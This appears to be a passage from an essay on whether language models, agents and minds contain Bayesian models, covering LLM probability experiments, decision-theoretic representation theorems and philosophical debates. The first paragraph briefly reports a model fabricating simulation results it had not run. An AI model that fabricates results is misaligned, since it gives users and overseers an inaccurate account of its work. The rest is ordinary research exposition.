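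Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, which brought them close to the exact posterior. Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian program throughout, and the remaining errors were arithmetic slips. In a harder version, where no formula gives the likelihood, Gemini-2.5-Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but then fabricated the results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the Bayesian program.

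A model that writes out Bayes' rule, inserts the stated prior and calculates the answer arguably meets even Xue and Rahnev's strict definition, provided that its answer depends on those steps. But this conclusion applies only to that problem and those aids. The same model failed without its reasoning mode, so its success does not show that it uses Bayes' rule whenever it faces uncertainty. The main experiments also did not present the same world under two different priors, which would be the most direct test of how a model responds to a changed prior.

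Filbry and colleagues found another limit when they asked three models about future events and looked for contradictions, such as probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for two mutually exclusive outcomes. Someone who bought a bet on each outcome at those prices would pay 1.10 and get back at most 1. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every model and rule tested. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The models seem to make their answers consistent with earlier ones in the same chat rather than draw on one lasting set of beliefs. This matters for transfer between tasks, which requires the same prior to guide behaviour in both.

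A system can give consistent probabilities without updating them correctly. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5 judged the chances of combinations of results in the 2020 US presidential election. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite almost always added to 1, though it sometimes rated a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. The study did not test how GPT-5 responds to new evidence, and a system that never changed its probabilities could do just as well on these questions.

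A simple test of updating is to change the order of the evidence. If the examples are independent draws from the same source, a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion in any order. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models only partly pass such tests, because the order of the examples in their input affects their predictions.

### Does training on Bayesian answers carry over?

The cage and protein problems state every probability. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models instead had to infer what a simulated user wanted from the user's choices. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It was then told which flight the user preferred. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights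 without giving feedback.

For comparison, a Bayesian program began with equal probabilities for 624 possible users and updated them after every choice. Its accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Guessing would give 33%. Most of the eight language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, while people went from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

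Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further. Some copies learned to imitate an assistant that always knew the right flight, and others learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses.

| Model | Accuracy after five rounds, no extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
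| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian program's guesses, even when some are wrong, than from the right answers. In the first round the assistant knows nothing about the user, so a model cannot learn from the evidence why a particular flight is right. The program's guess depends only on the prior and the choices so far, so the model has a consistent rule to learn. After training on these guesses, the models made the same recommendation as the program about 80% of the time.

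Qiu and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to variants of the flight task, to hotel recommendations, and to shopping among real products, for which a full Bayesian model would be hard to build. The models therefore had not just memorised a table of flights. But this transfer does not show that they learned to use Bayes' rule in general, because all these tasks involve inferring someone's taste from earlier choices. A model could also improve on all of them by learning to favour options that resemble the user's past choices, and to favour them more strongly as those choices accumulate.

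The transfer tests changed the type of product, not just the prior. The researchers also tried other priors for the Bayesian program that produced the training examples, but the results changed little. The flight task may therefore not be a sensitive test of which prior a model has learned.

### The missing test of payoffs

None of these studies changes the payoffs alone. Qiu and colleagues describe each user's preferences as a reward function, but these preferences are the hidden state that the model has to infer. The model's task is always to recommend the flight that the user would choose. In the gambling tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, the probability or average size of the rewards varies from one episode to the next, but this too is hidden and has to be inferred. Orhan and Ma tried a different penalty for errors, but they trained networks with that penalty from the start, so they did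 not test transfer to a new penalty.

A small change would turn the cage problem into such a test. When A has a posterior probability of 41% and both correct choices pay the same, B is the better choice. If a correct choice of A pays 2 and a correct choice of B pays 1, A has an expected payoff of 0.82 against 0.59 for B, so A is better. The experimenter could also ask for the probability of A, which should stay at 41%. If a model changed both its choice and its reported probability, the payoffs would be affecting its beliefs. The experimenter could run the same test with the model's reasoning mode switched off to find out whether it adapts without writing out the calculation.

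## If a system passed every such test, would it have to contain a probabilistic model?

Nobody can run every possible transfer test, but we can ask whether a system that would pass them all must contain a probabilistic model. If not, passing a handful of tests cannot prove that a system has one. Several theorems derive probabilities from an agent's choices. People accept the mathematics but disagree about whether the probabilities are in the agent or only in our description of it.

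### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person's preferences can be enough to determine probabilities for that person. Gaifman and Liu's *Context-dependent Utilities* summarises his framework, in which an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. A ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise is an act. Savage considers a person's preferences between all possible acts, including ones nobody would ever offer, and requires these preferences to obey certain axioms. For example, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. And if two acts have the same consequence in some state, that shared consequence must not affect which act the person prefers.

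If a person's preferences obey all the axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility for each consequence, and the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Under this theory, someone who is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry must give rain a probability of 50%. The complete class theorem takes the payoffs as given and finds a prior to match a good decision rule, whereas Savage derives both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences alone.

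The result is an "as if" description, because Savage proved that suitable numbers exist, not that the person has them in mind. An infinite table listing the preferred act in every pair would also obey the axioms if its entries were consistent. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that such theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief are.

### When money is worth more in the rain

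Savage's probabilities are unique only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined what happens when utilities may depend on the state. Suppose that two people are each indifferent between the rain ticket and the dry ticket, but for different reasons:

| | Probability of rain | Utility of £10 in rain | Utility of £10 if dry | Expected utility of rain ticket | Expected utility of dry ticket |
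|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second person | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The second person thinks rain is less likely but would need a taxi home, so money is worth twice as much to them in the rain. If this doubling applies to every sum of money, the two people will agree about every ticket. In general, dividing a state's probability by any positive number and multiplying all the utilities in that state by the same number does not change the ranking of the acts, even after rescaling the probabilities to add to 1.

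New evidence does not help us tell the two people apart either. If dark clouds are four times as probable before rain as before a dry day, seeing them raises the first person's odds of rain from 1:1 to 4:1 and the second person's from 1:2 to 2:1. Since the second person values money twice as much in the rain, both now value the rain ticket four times as much as the dry one. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but we still cannot tell from their choices what either believes.

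*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms do not imply that utilities are the same in every state. It concludes that nobody can use choices that satisfy the axioms to test whether Savage's probabilities are the person's real beliefs.

A transfer test with an announced prior can distinguish the two people. If a forecaster they both trust gives rain a probability of 50%, the first person stays indifferent and the second now prefers the rain ticket. But the experimenter has to assume that the second person believed the forecast. Otherwise, the second person could still value money equally in both states and now think the probability of rain is two thirds.

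### An environment that changes

Savage's theorem does not connect a person's probabilities to the world. Someone could obey all its axioms while believing that it rains every day in the Sahara. Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that this response could be the same in every state. People often cite the theorem for the stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

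Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. It can therefore predict what will happen if someone interferes, which a record of correlations usually cannot. They measure a decision by its regret, the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

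A small example shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether some grass is wet, and a correct bet pays 1. An experimenter wants to see what the bets reveal about a sprinkler. The experimenter announces that one of two interventions will happen, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and then varies q until the agent's bet switches. At that point, the grass must have a 50% chance of being wet.

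| First intervention | Second intervention | Bet switches when q is | Chance of wet grass after the first intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the sprinkler on | Dry the grass | 0.625 | 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8 |
| Turn the sprinkler off | Wet the grass | 0.714 | 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.714 = 0.3 |
| Leave everything alone | Wet the grass | 0.833 | 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.833 = 0.4 |

The first two rows show that the sprinkler makes the grass wetter. If a running sprinkler and wet grass merely tended to occur together, turning the sprinkler on or off by hand would make no difference, and both rows would give the same chance. The experimenter can work out from the third row how often the sprinkler runs when nobody interferes. Its chance of 0.4 is one fifth of the way from 0.3 to 0.8, so the sprinkler runs 20% of the time. The full proof works backwards in this way from the variables that directly affect the payoff to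 their causes, then to the causes of those causes.

If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the switching points become less precise. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent might switch at any point where the chance of wet grass is between 45% and 55%. In the first row, q could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69, so the experimenter would estimate the true chance of 0.8 as between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

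The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decision does not affect the environment. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and that whoever recovers the model knows the payoffs. The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well after every change to any single variable and after every random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would still reveal part of the model.

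The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. For example, a variable might change how widely the payoffs vary but leave their average exactly the same. An agent that maximises its average payoff would never respond to this variable, so nobody could infer the variable from its choices.

The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that anyone who knew the payoffs and how the agent would act after every change could work out the model. Richens and Everitt therefore call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

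### One environment and many goals

The sprinkler experiment changes the environment and keeps the payoffs fixed, like a transfer test with a new prior or a new cue. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead keep the environment fixed and give the agent many different goals, some of which consist of long sequences of steps.

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time it is pushed, and a robot has to push it ten times. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: raise its left arm and then open the door at most k times, or raise its right arm and then open it more than k times. The arm it raises therefore shows which outcome its policy favours. When k is 6, the chance of at most 6 openings is 35%, so a good robot raises its right arm. When k is 7, the chance of at most 7 openings is 62%, so it raises its left arm. The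 switch between 6 and 7 implies that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes.

More pushes give a more precise answer. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in recovering a probability p is at most

√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one (δ = 0.5) gives an error of at most 0.09 with goals of 101 steps.

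This theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and always responds the same way to the same history and goal. It also assumes that the probabilities stay constant and that the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose partly at random. A model can still be recovered from an agent that randomises, but it is less accurate.

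Real agents usually succeed at some goals and fail completely at others, so they don't meet the condition that δ applies to every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

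Agents that only have to achieve something on their next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, put no useful limits on the probabilities. An agent can choose the more promising of two actions without revealing how likely either is to succeed. Most transfer tests on people involve single choices of this kind, so the 2025 theorem does not apply to them. The 2024 theorem does cover single choices. The sprinkler experiment mixes in an outcome of known probability, so the unknown probability can be measured against it.

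Handling new environments requires more knowledge than handling new goals. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan for any goal by knowing how they change. It only needs to know which one causes the other if someone might interfere with one of them.

### A model the agent may never use

Both recovery procedures use only the agent's choices, so they return the same model for any two agents that make the same choices. One agent might consult a causal model before every bet, while another might store the three switching points from the sprinkler table and compare q with the one that applies. Both have "learned" the model in the sense of the theorem, because it can be recovered from their choices. Similarly, an exchange rate can be recovered from a shop's price list in pounds and euros, even if nobody in the shop has worked it out.

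Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. Even so, an agent cannot handle long goals without having picked up detailed information about how its environment works, whatever form that information takes.

The recovered model may also involve no inference. In the door example, the robot can see everything that matters, so it has no hidden state to infer from cues and no posterior. In the sprinkler example, the recovered model does include probabilities for things the agent cannot see, including a prior for the sprinkler. But an agent that stored only switching points would never combine that prior with a likelihood.

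A Bayesian who reasons perfectly from a wrong prior may have a large regret, so their choices may reveal very little about the real environment. Richens and colleagues show that one can recover such an agent's own model by assuming that it acts nearly optimally according to that model. This would be useful for finding out what a Bayesian believes, but it cannot show that someone is Bayesian, because it assumes that they have a model.

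### The case for realism

Philosophers disagree about whether a successful Bayesian model describes anything inside the mind. Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, defends realism, the view that if such a model explains behaviour well, we have good reason to think it approximately true. The mind would then contain a prior and a likelihood, which would interact with the evidence to cause a posterior, and the posterior would cause an estimate or an action. Instrumentalists think the model is useful for predicting what people will do but gives us no reason to believe that these internal states exist.

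Rescorla's main argument applies a kind of reasoning used throughout science. Physicists, for example, believe in subatomic particles because theories that include them explain so much. If we accept that reasoning in physics, he argues, we should accept it for Bayesian models that explain behaviour just as well.

Changed priors give realists a more specific argument. Rescorla describes an experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer (2011) in which people travelled along a path in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce the distance. Each session used mostly short, medium or long distances, and people's estimates moved towards the average for that session. A realist can explain the shift at every distance by a single change to the prior. An instrumentalist can describe how people respond in each session, but has no comparable explanation for why all the responses shift together.

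This is a good argument against a table that stores a separate response for each distance. It is weaker evidence for a full prior distribution, because a person who kept a running average of recent distances and moved every estimate part of the way towards it would show the same shift. The running average would be an internal state, but it need not represent how probable each distance is.

Colombo and Seriès make the best-known case for instrumentalism in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012). They argue that Bayesian models, as neuroscientists actually use them, do not yet explain the mechanisms behind behaviour. In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann question whether explanatory success is a reason to think a model is true. They argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals, and that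 it is debatable whether the evidence supports it better. Rescorla thinks many Bayesian models do explain more than the alternatives. Much of this dispute is about how good the competing models are, so experiments that compare them, such as those on confidence, are directly relevant.

The philosopher Nico Orlandi objects that Bayesian models rely on priors without explaining where the priors come from. Rescorla replies that an incomplete theory can still explain a great deal. Newton did not explain why objects have the masses they do, and Darwin did not know how heredity worked. This reply is convincing if the experimenter has evidence for the prior from another task, but less convincing if a modeller chose the prior only to fit the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

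*Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* argues that whether a model is realist or instrumentalist is a separate question from whether it describes a mechanism or only inputs and outputs. A researcher who knows nothing about the neurons involved might still claim that a person really has a certain prior, and another might use a detailed model of neurons only to make predictions.

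### Pea plants that seem to weigh risks

The philosopher Ned Block accepts that explanatory success is often a sign of truth, but thinks Bayesian models are an exception. Animals that act as Bayes' rule prescribes have a large advantage, so we should expect evolution to produce such behaviour by whatever means are available, which need not include representing probabilities.

Block's example is an experiment on pea plants by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016). The researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, but kept the level constant in one pot and varied it in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. This is a sensible way to handle risk. If the average is 10 units, a plant that needs 8 to survive is safe with a constant supply, while a plant that needs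 12 has a chance only if the supply varies. But pea plants have no nervous system, so Block is confident that they do not represent averages or uncertainty.

A very simple rule could produce this pattern. Imagine that each root responds only to the nutrients it currently has, as follows:

| Nutrient level | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root growth | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10.5 |

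In poor soil, average growth is 2.5 in a pot whose nutrient level alternates between 0 and 4, compared with 1 in a pot held at 2. In rich soil, average growth is 9.25 in a pot that alternates between 6 and 10, compared with 10 in a pot held at 8. The plant appears to seek risk when nutrients are scarce and avoid it when they are plentiful, although no part of it compares the two pots.

Rescorla agrees that attributing beliefs to pea plants would be implausible. He points out that the experimenters set objective probabilities for the nutrient levels, and that roots can be sensitive to these without the plant having any subjective probabilities.

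Block's example shows that one pattern of apparently rational behaviour can arise without any representation of probability, but it does not show that a plant could pass transfer tests. If an experimenter changed how much nutrient the plant needed to survive, a root following the rule in the table would grow exactly as before. The more changes a system can handle, the harder it is to explain its behaviour with a rule like this.

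### Judging a system by what its parts do

Role-based views fall between instrumentalism and realism about the exact steps of a Bayesian calculation. Lippl and colleagues connect their broad sense of probabilistic representation to conceptual role semantics, the philosophical theory that a representation's meaning depends on the role it plays. To represent probabilities in this sense, a system needs only internal states that respond to evidence and guide behaviour roughly as probabilities should.

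The best argument for this view is that we treat other kinds of process the same way. Marr's adding machine, for example, is adding no matter which numeral system it uses. The main difficulty is model indeterminacy, meaning that different sets of assumptions can fit the same results. Passing many tests reduces this problem, because one set of assumptions has to fit all the results.

A role-based view that requires one internal state to play the same role in many tasks can also distinguish a table from a model. If a system stores the variance of the prior once, altering that number would change its answers for every cue and payoff scheme, whereas altering one entry in a table would change only one answer. The two systems would differ in this way even if they behaved identically until someone altered them.

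Richens and Everitt describe a similar experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) on a neural network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found activity inside the network that represented the positions of the pieces. When they changed this activity, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. The experiment concerned the state of a board rather than probabilities, but the same method could test whether a network has a prior that it uses in several tasks.

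### A machine that looks everything up

In a 1981 paper, Block argued that behaviour alone can't settle what is happening inside a system. He imagined a machine that stores a table of every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers who wrote the table had done all the thinking.

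A similar machine could store the best response for every combination of prior, cue and payoff scheme. Logically, then, a system could pass every transfer test without containing a probabilistic model, although this machine's programmers would probably have used one.

It is much less clear that such a machine could exist. A pedestrian's decision might depend on 100 yes-or-no features of the scene, such as whether it is raining and whether the car has its headlights on. These features have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰, while a human brain has at most around 10¹⁵ connections. Learning is an even tighter limit, because someone who learned one entry every second for 80 years would have about 2.5 billion, enough for only 31 features. Evolution could not supply the rest, because the human genome has only about 3 billion letters.

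An experimenter can take advantage of this by choosing tests at random. If a table covers half of all possible situations, it has about a one in a million chance of containing the answers to 20 randomly chosen tests. This works only if the tests are unpredictable and the system cannot fill the gaps in the table by interpolation.

Block's argument still holds despite these limits, because he was asking what intelligence is, and an impossible machine is a legitimate example for that question. But someone who wants to know how a real brain or computer works can ignore lookup tables that would not fit inside it.

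Limits on speed count against some Bayesian systems too. Looking up an entry can be quick, but averaging over 100 hidden yes-or-no facts one combination at a time would take about 10³⁰ steps. A real system that handled such problems well would have to use structure in the problem to shorten the calculation, or approximate the answer.

Size and speed together therefore favour a compact system that reuses a few parts. To pass every test, it would need something that changes when the prior changes, stays the same when only the payoffs change, and affects every decision as the prior should. On a role-based view, whatever did this would be a prior. Xue and Rahnev's strict definition would still require the system to apply Bayes' rule explicitly, and a compact network that had learned to choose good actions directly from the evidence might not do so.
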